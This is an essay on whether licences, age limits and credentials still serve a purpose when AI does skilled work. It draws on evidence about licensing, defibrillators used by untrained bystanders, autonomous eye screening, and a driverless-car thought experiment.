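# Which licences, age limits and credentials should survive when AI does the skilled work

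## What licences, age limits and credentials check

Competence gates are rules that restrict an activity to people who have proved a skill, reached a minimum age or earned a credential. Drivers must pass a road test, surgeons must earn a degree and then a licence, and some activities require only a minimum age. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, estimate that licensing laws covered about 5% of American workers in 1950 and cover more than 20% today. The OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) gives a figure of around 22% for the European labour force.

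Legislators wrote nearly all of these rules on the assumption that the person who passes the test will do the work. With artificial intelligence (AI), that assumption can fail. A car can drive itself while the passenger reads, and software can interpret a scan or draft a contract for someone with no training in medicine or law. Very few of these rules test only skill, so even where it seems the AI's skill should be tested instead of the person's, it doesn't follow that the rule should be dropped.

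### Licences, certificates, registers, ages and diplomas

A licence is the strictest of these requirements. The Vermont Statutes' *Definitions* (2020) describe it as an "individual, nontransferable authorization" that lets a qualified person perform certain tasks and use the occupation's title. Anyone who does the work without one breaks the law. Certification protects only the title. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman gave the example of accountancy. In most American states at the time, anyone could practise as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could put the letters CPA after their names. Registration only requires practitioners to tell the state who and where they are and what they offer, and the state cannot turn anyone away.

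Nobody can meet an age limit by studying. The EU's new driving rules set a minimum age of 21 for professional bus drivers whether they complete the accelerated or the standard training, according to a European Parliament summary, so a fully trained 20-year-old still has to wait (with one exception). Age there stands in for something the training does not measure. Age limits can also be part of a licence. The think-tank paper *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (R Street, 2026) reports that the average American licence requires 362 days of education, one state examination and almost $300 in fees, and that licences for low- and middle-income jobs typically set a minimum age of 18.

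An employer's credential requirement is a private rule. A firm that hires only graduates excludes everyone else from its own jobs, but they can still do the same work for another firm or for themselves. Private rules can still shut people out of a whole market. The OECD mentions insurers that reimburse a treatment only when a licensed specialist provides it, which for most patients has the same effect as a legal ban on other providers.

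In principle, a legislature should choose the least restrictive regulation that protects the public. The Vermont Statutes' *Criteria and standards* makes this law by ranking the options: stronger civil and criminal remedies first, registration where the threat to the public is small, certification where consumers have a real interest in relying on qualifications, and licensing only when nothing else would protect the public. In practice, regulation has mostly become stricter. Carollo and colleagues found that in American records from 1870 to 2020, licensing eventually replaced more than half of all certification and registration policies. They also found that states seldom repealed licensing requirements, so a requirement that has lost its purpose will probably remain unless legislators remove it.

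### The jobs a single gate does

The driving licence is a good example because it checks more than whether someone can handle a car. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets tests of knowledge, skill and behaviour in traffic. It also sets fitness standards, including for eyesight, hearing, epilepsy, sleep apnoea, alcohol and drugs.

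That part is execution skill, the ability to carry out the task, and most people would name it first. The classic legal statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Dent had practised medicine since 1876 on the basis of a diploma from a Cincinnati college that the state board of health did not consider reputable. A jury convicted him of practising without the board's certificate, the trial court fined him $50, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The justices held that a state may demand skill and learning, provided that the requirements suit the profession and people can meet them by reasonable study. They expected the requirements to grow as medicine discovered new treatments, and the case gave them no reason to consider whether a discovery might reduce them.

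Judgement is different from skill. A driver with the skill to brake on ice still needs judgement to decide when to stay at home because of it. A related legal concept is decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and make a choice that the law will treat as one's own. Age limits do much of the checking for judgement and capacity, but they are crude, since some 15-year-olds have better judgement than some 40-year-olds.

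A gate can also ensure that somebody competent is present when things go wrong. With an AI, this is the problem of fallback, meaning what happens and who acts when the AI cannot continue safely. A similar problem arises in human work. The OECD cites a point from Australia's Productivity Commission that the extra training behind a licence may matter only in a few difficult cases with potentially serious consequences. Someone who watched only routine procedures might conclude that the training was a waste.

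A licence also makes its holder answerable, because the state can take it away. European drivers can lose the right to drive for drink-driving or for failing to meet the fitness standards, as the European Union notes in its companion directive on disqualifications. Even a bare register makes people somewhat answerable. Friedman disliked nearly all occupational regulation, but he allowed that a city might register taxi drivers and make them display a number. He reasoned that a driver who picks someone up at night is well placed to rob them, and that the victim would then need to remember only the number.

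Licences also inform buyers. Everyone may need a physician, the justices observed in *Dent*, but "comparatively few can judge" a physician's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on the licence. They also rely on it as a sign of honesty. In *Hawker v. New York* (1898), which concerned a state law barring convicted felons from practising medicine, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "Character is as important a qualification as knowledge". Many American licences still require "good moral character", according to Plemmons and Timmons (2021) in *Occupational Licensing*. Character requirements can easily be abused. Friedman collected examples from the early Cold War, including a Texas statute that made would-be pharmacists swear they were not communists and a Washington state rule that required veterinarians to sign a similar oath before treating animals.

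Some licence requirements and age limits also protect the people they exclude. A minimum driving age protects both other road users and the 14-year-old who would otherwise be driving. The fitness standard on epilepsy likewise protects drivers prone to seizures.

The last job, restricting competition, appears in no statute's list of purposes. The Vermont Statutes' *Policy and purpose* says the state regulates occupations "solely for the purpose of protecting the public", but every entry requirement also restricts competition, which people already in the trade have reason to like. Carollo and colleagues looked at nine major occupations and found that the chance of a state regulating one of them rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of practitioners founding a state association. They also found that trades facing more competition from immigrants were more likely to become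 regulated. Protecting the public also played a part, since trades where mistakes do more harm to customers were licensed more often and, on average, earlier.

### The economic argument, for and against

Economists who defend licensing start from the problem that buyers can't judge the quality of some services, even afterwards. These services are called credence goods. Medical care is an example, because patients can die under the best doctor or recover under a poor one. According to the OECD, buyers who can't tell good from bad will pay only for the average quality they expect. A seller can then deliver less than the average and still charge for it, good sellers get no reward for their quality, and the market for high quality may fail altogether. A minimum standard limits how far quality can fall.

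The other half of the case for licensing concerns harm to people outside the transaction. A company may be content with a sloppy audit that misleads its creditors and investors. *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*, by Pasquale and Vaheesan, gives the example of an untrained plumber, who can flood an entire apartment building.

Friedman thought that harm to third parties, such as an epidemic started by a physician, might justify a licence, but only after weighing the drawbacks of licensing. He considered harm to the patient alone a matter between patient and physician. In his view, certification could give patients the information they lacked, and a patient who still chose an uncertified healer would be doing so knowingly. The disagreement is over whether information is enough. It probably is for someone with time to choose an accountant, but that is much less plausible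 for someone in an ambulance.

The case against licensing is that it raises prices and reduces the number of suppliers. American medicine is the usual example. Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, economists quoted in Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026), report that the US population over 64 grew by 140% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The OECD finds no strong evidence that regulation raises quality in practice, though patients might accept higher prices and fewer doctors if it did.

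Carollo and colleagues turn the trade-off into a small model, and it bears directly on AI. Let $z$ be the amount of training that a licence demands. When licence fees are negligible, the effect of a little more training on social welfare $W$ is roughly

$$\frac{\partial \ln W}{\partial z} \approx \frac{\epsilon s}{\epsilon+\sigma}\left(v-\rho\right)$$

where $v$ is the extra value that customers place on the service because of the training, $\rho$ is the average cost of acquiring it, and $s$ is the occupation's share of employment. The two Greek letters in the fraction are positive constants: $\epsilon$ describes how readily customers switch between services, and $\sigma$ how readily workers switch between occupations. More training is worth having as long as $v$ exceeds $\rho$. The effect on the wage $w$ in the licensed trade is different:

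$$\frac{\partial \ln w}{\partial z} = \frac{\epsilon v+\sigma\rho}{\epsilon+\sigma}$$

Now suppose that an AI does the work so well that customers gain nothing from the human's training, so $v$ is zero. Every further day of required training then makes society poorer, yet the wage still rises because the requirement keeps newcomers out. People already in the occupation gain most when the law exempts them from the new requirement, as licensing statutes often do. So the people with the most to say about whether a skill test is still necessary will often be those who earn more because of it. However, the model counts only what customers value, so harm to other people, such as a flooded neighbour or an infected stranger, would have to be counted separately.

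Pasquale and Vaheesan defend the wage effect. They ask whether a town is better off with 100 hairdressers earning $10,000 a year than with 50 earning $20,000, and argue that licensing gives workers back some of the bargaining power they lost as unions declined. This is a serious argument about incomes, but it would justify limiting the number of workers just as well as testing them, and it doesn't help decide what the test should contain.

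### Who does what when a machine does the work

An ordinary motorist decides on the trip, drives, watches for trouble and gets to the destination. One person fills every role, so one licence can cover them all. Using an AI separates these roles. The performer is the person or AI that carries out the skilled task. The principal is the person who decides that the task should be done and instructs the performer. The overseer has a duty to check, correct or stop the AI. The person served is the passenger, patient or client for whom the task is done, and the provider is the organisation that builds or operates the AI and offers its service. If a mother books a driverless car to take her son to football, she is the principal, the driving system is the performer and her son is the person served. The company that runs the car is the provider, and an employee who monitors the car from a control room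 is the overseer.

When an AI performs a task, the human no longer needs the skill to carry it out, at least while everything goes well. Some of the other reasons for these checks may also disappear. Friedman's reason for numbering taxi drivers was the risk of robbery by the driver, which a driverless car does not carry. Somebody still has to vouch for quality, because a passenger can judge a driving system no better than a patient can judge a surgeon, but it is now the system that needs examining. Answerability may pass to the provider. The Vermont Statutes already direct the state to regulate the business rather than its employees where a risky service reaches the public mainly through unregulated businesses. Whatever stays with a human is residual competence, meaning what a human must still know or be able to do once the AI performs the task.

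### Four people and one driverless car

Suppose a driverless car can handle an entire trip across town. If something fails, it pulls over and the provider's staff take control remotely, so nobody in the car has to touch the controls. Four people each want to ride home in it alone at eleven at night: a licensed driver, a blind adult, a drunk adult and a 15-year-old.

The licensed driver has passed every check, but none of them matters on this trip because AI does the driving. The road test established a skill that the driver doesn't need here, and the ride would be just as safe if a court had suspended the licence last month for speeding.

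A blind adult fails the eyesight standard for drivers, which exists mainly to ensure execution skill and partly to protect the driver. A self-driving car takes over the task that required eyesight, and the blind passenger's judgement is as good as anyone's. The passenger may still have to do part of the fallback job, leaving a stopped car safely, which no driving test measures. If the car stops on a dark road and the passenger has to get out, someone or something must explain where the kerb is and which side the traffic is on. Spoken instructions would help a lot, and the provider is responsible for supplying them.

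The drunk adult may hold a valid licence, but drink has taken away the skill and some of the judgement for the night. The main reason for the rule against drink-driving is the danger to other road users. That danger disappears when the passenger isn't driving, and refusing the ride might even bring it back if the person then drives home. Judgement still matters to a lesser degree, since somebody has to give the right address and stay in the car until it arrives. The passenger's own safety is also at stake. A human taxi driver might notice that a customer had stopped responding, and a driverless car removes that chance. But that protection came from having another person in the car, not from the customer's driving licence.

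The 15-year-old is the hardest case of the four. This rider may be sober, have good eyesight and even drive well, so lack of skill was never the only objection. The age limit also served as a check on judgement and protected the young person, and both purposes still matter to some degree when AI drives. The rider has to be able to decide whether to cross town at that hour, and to cope if the car stops halfway. If a parent books the ride, the parent becomes the principal and decides whether the trip should happen, so the 15-year-old only needs to be able to cope. The driving age is a poor measure of that ability, and plenty of 15-year-olds already take the night bus. A society that worries about them riding alone in driverless cars would do better to set a minimum age for passengers and debate it openly.

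All four answers assume that nobody in the car ever has to take over. If the car might hand control to the person inside at ten seconds' notice, that person again needs execution skill, along with eyesight and sobriety, and of the four only the licensed driver should get in. The driver-assistance systems common in cars on sale require even more of the human, who has to watch the road the whole time. According to the European Commission's *Modernised EU rules driving licences and driving disqualifications enter force* (2025), the new European driving tests will cover these systems and other automated technologies.

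## Whether licensing improves the quality of work

Legislators defend licences mainly by arguing that they keep bad work off the market. If a licence never did that, dropping it when an AI takes over the work would not lower quality, though it might do other harm. The research is mostly unfavourable to licensing. *Appendix C*, a list compiled by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, covers 29 studies. Five found that licensing improved quality, twelve found no effect, nine had mixed results and three found that quality got worse.

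The tally should not carry much weight. An experiment in which judges scored florists' work counts as much as a study of women dying in childbirth, and three of the five favourable studies are about estate agents. What each study compared and measured matters more.

### Midwives

The best evidence for licensing is about a century old. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 American states brought in licences for midwives. Most women at the start of that period gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife in charge, so their survival depended on that person far more directly than it would in a modern hospital. Before these laws anyone could practise as a midwife, so the study compares a licence with no licence at all. The basic equation is

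$$\ln M_{st}=\beta_0+\beta_1 L_{st}+X_{st}\beta_2+v_s+w_t+\varepsilon_{st}$$

where $M_{st}$ is the maternal death rate in state $s$ during year $t$, counted for every 100,000 babies born alive. $L_{st}$ equals one if the state required a licence that year and zero if it did not. $X_{st}$ holds other influences, such as the number of physicians. The terms $v_s$ and $w_t$ absorb lasting differences between states and changes that affected the whole country, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the error. That leaves $\beta_1$ to show whether deaths fell further where a licence came in than where it did not. The estimate was −0.076, or about 7% fewer deaths, and it hardly moved as Anderson and colleagues added controls. Midwives attended some 40% of births before the First World War. If the laws left that share alone and only midwives' patients benefited, deaths among those patients fell by 7.3/40, or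 about 18%.

Deaths from tetanus, and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall when the new laws came in. They should have fallen too if the improvement came from everyone learning about germs at the time.

The licence requirements are the most useful part of this evidence for the question of AI. In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the law, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Maternal deaths fell by about 5% in those states. The five states that set an exam did not do detectably better. The fall looked larger in the five that required graduation from a midwifery school, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that all three kinds of law worked equally well. One instructor in South Carolina described the teaching as mostly "what not to do, and the simple rules for ordinary cleanliness".

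Midwives also learned when to call a physician. New Jersey and Washington required them to do so if labour became abnormal, and Mississippi judged applicants partly on their reputation for doing it. Deaths from causes other than childbed fever fell by about 7% as well, which Anderson and colleagues interpret as a sign that licensed midwives recognised complications and got help in time. Handing over to a physician is a fallback in the sense used for driverless cars, and it seems to have saved lives without midwives becoming experts in obstetrics.

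Studies from the period found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife, even though most states already licensed doctors. Doctors may have had the harder cases, but they also overused forceps and carried infection from other patients. Reid (2012) points out in *Mrs Killer and Dr Crook* that England's national figures for stillbirths, early infant deaths and maternal deaths did not show the expected improvement after the Midwives Act of 1902. A national trend is weaker evidence than a comparison between states, since nobody knows what would have happened without the Act, but the American result may not hold everywhere.

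### Stricter licences in trades that already have them

Most later research asks whether strict licensing leads to better work than lenient licensing. *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (NBER, 1997) summarises a study by the economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle, who graded American states by their pass rates on the dental exam and how readily they accepted dentists from elsewhere. The strictest states passed fewer than 80% of candidates and the most lenient more than 90%. They compared the teeth of young Air Force recruits who had grown up in states of differing strictness and found that strictness had no effect. They estimated that prices would rise by 14 to 16% if a state went from the lowest level of regulation to the highest. Dentists in strict states earned 10% more.

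The condition of recruits' teeth is a better measure of dentists' work than patients' opinions are. But states also differ in diet and drinking water, which could hide a small benefit from stricter exams. The study is good evidence against failing more dental candidates, but it provides little evidence about abolishing the exam, because none of the recruits grew up in a place where people could practise dentistry without a licence.

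There is much more data on ordinary household jobs. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than a million requests on an American website where customers hire tradespeople such as plumbers and painters. Workers could upload a licence, which the site typically took about six days to verify before it displayed a badge. Because the worker had the same licence before and after the badge appeared, the delay isolates the effect of customers knowing about it. Customers were no more likely to hire a worker once the badge appeared, but they were noticeably more likely to do so after the worker's first review.

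Customers may ignore badges because they assume the state has already screened out incompetent workers. Farronato and colleagues also ran a survey, in which 37% of people who had recently hired such a worker did not know whether the law required a licence. They therefore also compared strict and lenient states, scoring each licence on its fees, exams, experience and other requirements. One standard deviation on this scale is roughly the difference between pest controllers in Oregon, who pay $206 and pass two exams, and plumbers in Rhode Island, who also need five years' experience and must be at least 22. That much extra strictness raised the prices customers paid by about 3% and had no detectable effect on five-star reviews or on whether customers used the site again.

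*The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) reaches much the same result on a larger scale, covering 38 occupations and 15 million American business establishments. Licensing was generally not associated with higher consumer ratings, and in some cases it was associated with lower ones.

Ratings reflect only what customers notice. Someone who hires an electrician can tell whether the lights work and whether the electrician came on time, but not whether the wiring will start a fire in eight years. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their data may miss rare but very serious mistakes and harm to third parties. Defenders of licensing worry most about these cases, so the ratings are not evidence against much of their argument.

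### Licensed and unlicensed drivers on the same app

Uber's records avoid part of this problem because drivers' phones register hard braking and acceleration whether or not the passenger notices. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares trips by licensed and unlicensed drivers in two places. In New Jersey, drivers licensed in New York City competed for passengers with local drivers who needed no licence. In Houston, new drivers started without a licence after the state of Texas overrode the city's requirement in 2017. Uber's software generally sends the closest driver, so passengers don't choose their driver and licensed drivers don't get the easier trips.

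Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing improved ratings or driving. In Houston, the newcomers were indistinguishable from the previously licensed drivers on both measures, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience.

Near-random dispatch shares out trips fairly, but it does not randomise who gets a licence, so licensed and unlicensed drivers may differ in other ways. CLEAR, a research-review service of the US Department of Labor, raised this objection to an earlier version of the work in Hicks's 2022 dissertation and rated its causal evidence as low. The New York licence cost at least $2,000 and required a defensive-driving course, a 24-hour course for hired drivers and a fingerprint check, according to CLEAR's *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*. In the dissertation, drivers who held it got lower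 star ratings in New Jersey but braked hard less often. In Houston, CLEAR notes, previously licensed drivers got higher ratings but braked hard more often. Opposite results in two cities are roughly what one would expect if the licence had little effect and the results mostly reflected other differences between the drivers.

The differences in ratings were small. In an early draft by Hall and colleagues, the New Jersey gap was about a twentieth of a star, in a system where passengers gave five stars to nearly 86% of American trips.

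Uber was checking all of its drivers, so we can't conclude that nobody needs to check them. Athey, Castillo and Chandar, in *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, found from phone movement data that drivers improved after Uber warned them about low ratings. A licence adds less when a company already measures every trip and can act on what it finds. This is even more true of a fleet of driverless cars, whose provider can record far more than hard braking.

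### Nurse practitioners and physicians

Emergency medicine is a harder test, since patients there can die of a mistake and can rarely judge the care they get. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022, revised December 2025) compares physicians with nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. Since December 2016 the US Veterans Health Administration has let nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision. A simple comparison would overstate how well nurse practitioners perform, because emergency departments give them the healthier patients. Chan and Chen therefore used the staff rota. Patients who arrive when more nurse practitioners are on duty are more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to how ill they are.

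Across 1.1 million visits, nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer and spent 7% more on their emergency care than physicians did. Their patients also had more preventable hospital stays in the following 30 days, a difference equal to 20% of the average rate. Chan and Chen found no statistically significant difference in deaths. The gaps in length of stay and cost were smaller for patients with milder and simpler conditions, and the gaps in some outcomes appeared to narrow as staff gained experience. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, yet Chan and Chen estimate that giving them a quarter of all patients would cost the Veterans Health Administration $129 million more a year than using physicians alone. If they took only the simplest quarter of cases, the extra cost would be about a fifth of what it is for cases of average complexity.

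Longer training probably does help here, most of all in complicated cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of licensing, because both groups hold licences and the two professions also select different people. But it does show that a credential is a weak guide to how well an individual performs. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperforms a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. Within either profession, the gap in yearly medical spending between clinicians at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the ranking is around $900,000, about three times the average gap between the professions.

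### Where a licence has something to add

The results are more consistent than they seem. Licensing helped in midwifery, where a mistake could kill, mothers could not judge a midwife's skill, and nothing else kept standards up. It made no visible difference to house painting, where customers can see the result and read earlier customers' reviews. In the published version of their home-services study, Farronato and colleagues report some evidence that consumers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, which fits this pattern.

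Liability can also replace some of the protection a licence provides, but only when the victim can trace the harm. A householder whose new shower floods the kitchen knows whom to sue, but the family of a woman who died of fever in 1910 could hardly have proved that the midwife had infected her. AI advice will produce both traceable and untraceable harms, and it would be odd to regulate them the same way.

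Most of the benefit also seems to come from the first requirements. A short course in hygiene cut maternal deaths, while tougher dental exams did not measurably improve recruits' teeth. I would not extend this to surgery, because nobody has tested letting people operate after only a short course.

### What an exam shows about a person, and about an AI

An exam tests a small part of what a job requires. It works for people, to the extent that it does, because they usually pick up untested skills while acquiring the knowledge it tests. A medical graduate who can answer questions about drug interactions has normally spent years around patients, and has learned to notice when someone looks worse than an hour ago, or to ask a colleague when unsure.

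Statisticians would put it as follows. Let $s$ be the exam score and $u$ some ability that the exam leaves out. If the two have a linear relationship among human candidates, the best guess at the untested ability is

$$E[u\mid s]=\mu_u+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_s}\,(s-\mu_s)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations among those candidates and $\rho$ is the correlation between score and ability. Every term on the right except the score comes from people. An AI learned in another way, largely from text that may include old exam papers, so the human values of $\rho$ and $\mu_u$ do not apply to it. It might have a perfect score and very little of $u$, or more of $u$ than any human candidate. The score can't settle which.

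Candidates in a bar exam get the facts of an invented dispute in writing and have to apply the law to them. Real clients sometimes leave out an embarrassing letter, or don't know that it matters. A human lawyer has at least spent a lifetime among people who leave things out. The exam doesn't test whether an AI that writes excellent answers would also think to ask for the letter.

Even among humans, exams seem only loosely linked to the quality of practice. Midwives in the exam states did no better than those with basic instruction, and stricter dental boards did not produce healthier teeth. The wide spread among the veterans' physicians also suggests a loose link, since all of them had the credential. Earlier work by Law and Kim, as described by Anderson and colleagues, did find lower maternal mortality in states with tougher licensing rules for physicians. But that finding rests on two years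 of data and on an index that combines exams with schooling and internships.

This evidence leaves out people who fail the exam, because they don't practise. An exam could therefore be excellent at excluding dangerous practitioners without predicting how well the others work. After Illinois began licensing medical practitioners in 1877, its board of health estimated that the law had driven at least 1,400 people without medical degrees out of the state, but nobody knows how their patients would have fared if they had stayed.

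Testers can measure how good an AI's decisions are before it treats patients. They can give it thousands of past cases, including the complicated ones where nurse practitioners did worse than physicians, and compare its decisions with what happened to the patients. They can also let it make mistakes without hurting anyone, which a medical board cannot do with a candidate. The results apply only to the version tested, so a provider that changes the model has to test it again.

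## Devices that let untrained people do skilled tasks

For defibrillation, the electric shock that can restore a normal heartbeat, emergency medicine now tests the machine instead of the person using it. Defibrillation used to require someone who could read a heart trace. An automated external defibrillator (AED), the box on the wall of an airport or gym, reads the trace itself, so anyone can use it. Regulators have since relaxed the requirements for human expertise in some eye screening, medicines, hearing aids and light aircraft, but have seldom removed them entirely.

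### How a defibrillator reads the heart

The skilled step in defibrillation is telling which patients a shock could help. Many cardiac arrests begin with ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of pumping, and a shock can stop the quivering. A shock doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity, and it could injure someone who has only fainted.

The user of an automated external defibrillator (AED) sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal, and software classifies it in a few seconds. Under the American Heart Association's scheme, the device should shock fibrillation with waves above 0.2 millivolts and very fast rhythms from the heart's lower chambers, but not a normal beat or a nearly flat line. If the rhythm is shockable, a semi-automated AED prompts the user to press a button, while a fully automated one delivers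 the shock without the user's help, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*. Otherwise the device withholds the shock, and the user should continue chest compressions.

An AED's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, the share of shockable rhythms it detects, and its specificity, the share of other rhythms for which it correctly withholds a shock. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) compared one model's readings from 285 patients of the Paris Fire Brigade with the judgement of three emergency physicians. The AED detected 657 of 692 episodes of fibrillation, a sensitivity of 94.9%, and wrongly advised a shock in 10 of 1,720 other readings. The lead author works for the manufacturer. The users were professional rescuers, but the software would have read the same signals whoever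 had attached the pads.

The Association deliberately sets a higher target for recognising a normal rhythm (above 99% specificity) than for detecting fibrillation (above 90% sensitivity). The device can often correct a missed shock because it checks again after a couple of minutes of compressions. A device that performs well on average can still perform poorly on rare cases. In a 2025 study of children's cardiac arrests, *Automated external defibrillator*, the software recognised 71 of 73 episodes of ordinary fibrillation but only two of six very fast rhythms. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose AED mistook a disturbance in the upper chambers of the heart for ventricular fibrillation and shocked him.

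### Schoolchildren, students and airport passengers

*Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals* (Gundry et al., 1999) compared how 15 schoolchildren who had never used an AED and 22 emergency technicians and paramedics used one on a manikin. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock and the professionals took 67. Everyone placed the pads acceptably and stayed clear of the manikin during the shock.

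Whether 23 seconds matters depends on how long a professional would take to arrive. Letting a bystander act is better when

$$q_b\,S(t_b) > q_p\,S(t_p)$$

where $q$ is the chance of delivering the shock properly, $S(t)$ is the chance that a shock after $t$ minutes succeeds, and $b$ and $p$ stand for the bystander and the professional. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, cite a rule of thumb that defibrillation succeeds in 85% of cases during the first minute and that each further minute costs about ten percentage points. On that rule the children's slowness costs about four points, and waiting five minutes for an ambulance costs about fifty. A bystander could fail quite often and still be the better choice.

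Bystanders can usually work an automated defibrillator, at least on manikins. Beckers and colleagues tested 236 medical students in their first weeks of university, about 12% of whom had some earlier medical training. Without any instruction, 226 delivered a shock and 86% placed the pads correctly. A week later, after one 15-minute lecture, the average time to shock had fallen from 81 seconds to 57. Three students using the fully automated version failed even after the lecture, because the voice prompts confused them and they switched the device off while trying to press a shock button.

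Manikin tests leave out complications such as vomiting and distressed relatives, so the evidence from real cardiac arrests at Chicago's airports matters more. In *Public use of automated external defibrillators*, Caffrey, Willoughby and colleagues (2002) tracked every cardiac arrest in the terminals for two years after the city had installed AEDs a brisk walk of 60 to 90 seconds apart. Eighteen people had ventricular fibrillation, and rescuers revived 11 of them. For six of those 11, the rescuers had no training or experience in using an AED, though three of these rescuers had medical degrees. Ten of the 18 patients were alive a year later without brain damage. In four other suspected arrests, the device correctly withheld a shock.

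Distance from an AED explained most of the failures. In four cases of fibrillation, no AED was close by or nobody used one within five minutes, and all four patients died. Lance Becker, one of the researchers, told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that national advice had been that nobody should touch the devices without proper training, and that the results contradicted it. His point is fair, but a study of 18 patients with no comparison group can't show how many lives the AEDs saved.

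Two years later, Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues (2004) published *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a randomised trial with more than 19,000 volunteers at 993 sites such as shopping centres and apartment blocks. All the volunteers learned to recognise an arrest, call for help and give chest compressions. At half the sites, chosen at random, they also received AEDs and learned to use them. Thirty patients from the sites with AEDs survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 from the others. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.07 to 3.77, so the true benefit could have been small or very large. Nobody received an inappropriate shock. The recorded harms were mainly temporary distress among volunteers and stolen AEDs.

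The trial shows that people without medical careers can use AEDs well when they have instruction, retraining and a response plan. It is often cited as showing more, but it does not show that training is unnecessary. Results at the residential sites were disappointing, with only one survivor in each group. However well the software reads a heart rhythm, someone still has to see the collapse and fetch the device.

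### What happened to the training requirement

American law now mostly lets untrained bystanders use an automated external defibrillator (AED) and puts the duties on whoever owns the device. In January 2010, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still required everyone who operated an AED to have taken a course, according to *A Summary of Public Access Defibrillation Laws, United States, 2010* (Gilchrist, Schieb and colleagues, 2012). But 41 of the 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) protected untrained rescuers from lawsuits outright, and seven more did so on conditions such as calling an ambulance. By June 2017, 48 jurisdictions protected them, according to CDC's *Public Access Defibrillation (PAD) State Law Fact Sheet*. That equals the 2010 total with the conditional states included, so most of the change had probably happened before 2010.

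Training didn't disappear. In 2017, 45 jurisdictions had laws on training the people likely to respond at a given site, such as health club staff, and 30 required or encouraged AED lessons in schools. Lawmakers are still adding duties for institutions. The Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation (2025) reports that Montana, Florida, North Dakota, Texas and Vermont will require schools to have cardiac emergency plans by 2028. Teaching a skill widely while still allowing untrained people to act seems right when the skill helps but isn't essential.

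Meanwhile, the requirements for the machine became stricter. Many AEDs had reached the market because they resembled older devices, and manufacturers could make some design changes without telling the regulator. In an order (Federal Register, 2015), the FDA required manufacturers to get full approval before sale and to describe how and where they make the device. It cited more than 40 recalls since January 2011, affecting over two million AEDs. Manufacturers objected that the cost would make AEDs scarcer and that many failures came from poor maintenance. The FDA agreed that maintenance mattered but said its concern was design and manufacture.

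Since 2021, reports on automated external defibrillators (AEDs) in the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database have mentioned failed self-tests more than 13,600 times and failures to power up almost 11,800 times, but inappropriate or inadequate shocks only 489 times. These are counts of reports, including reports on professional models, and a failed self-test may lead to a repair before anyone needs the device. Even so, an AED seems much more likely to fail when needed than to shock someone who doesn't need it. Gilchrist and colleagues describe a survey of one Iowa county in which, after two years, no site followed all the recommended practices, and owners had let batteries run down and pads expire.

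Users can also make mistakes, particularly in placing the pads. In *Effect of patient clothing removal with scissors on time to defibrillation*, a 2026 simulation by Omatsu, Matsuyama and colleagues, only 10% of 40 students put the front pad in the right place. Professionals also did badly in another manikin study, *Impact of secondary anterior-posterior defibrillator pad placement on chest compression interruptions*, where Dutch ambulance teams placed none of their upper chest pads and only 11% of their lower ones correctly. Beckers and colleagues accepted a pad that covered half the target area, which probably explains much of the gap between their results and these. Remote help may be a less burdensome remedy than a licence. In *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, laypeople guided by video call did better than those working alone or with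 only a voice call.

### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. Screening normally requires a specialist to examine the eye or read photographs of it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, a system that reads the photographs itself. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics. Existing clinic staff with no previous experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training.

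The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It gave a result for 96% of patients. The FDA authorised it that year to report its finding without a doctor interpreting the image. The only results it can give are a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to be screened again in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result and the operator must retake them. Staff still have to exclude patients outside its authorised use, such as those with blurred vision, and get the others to sit still for the camera. Someone also has to make sure that patients with a positive result see a specialist.

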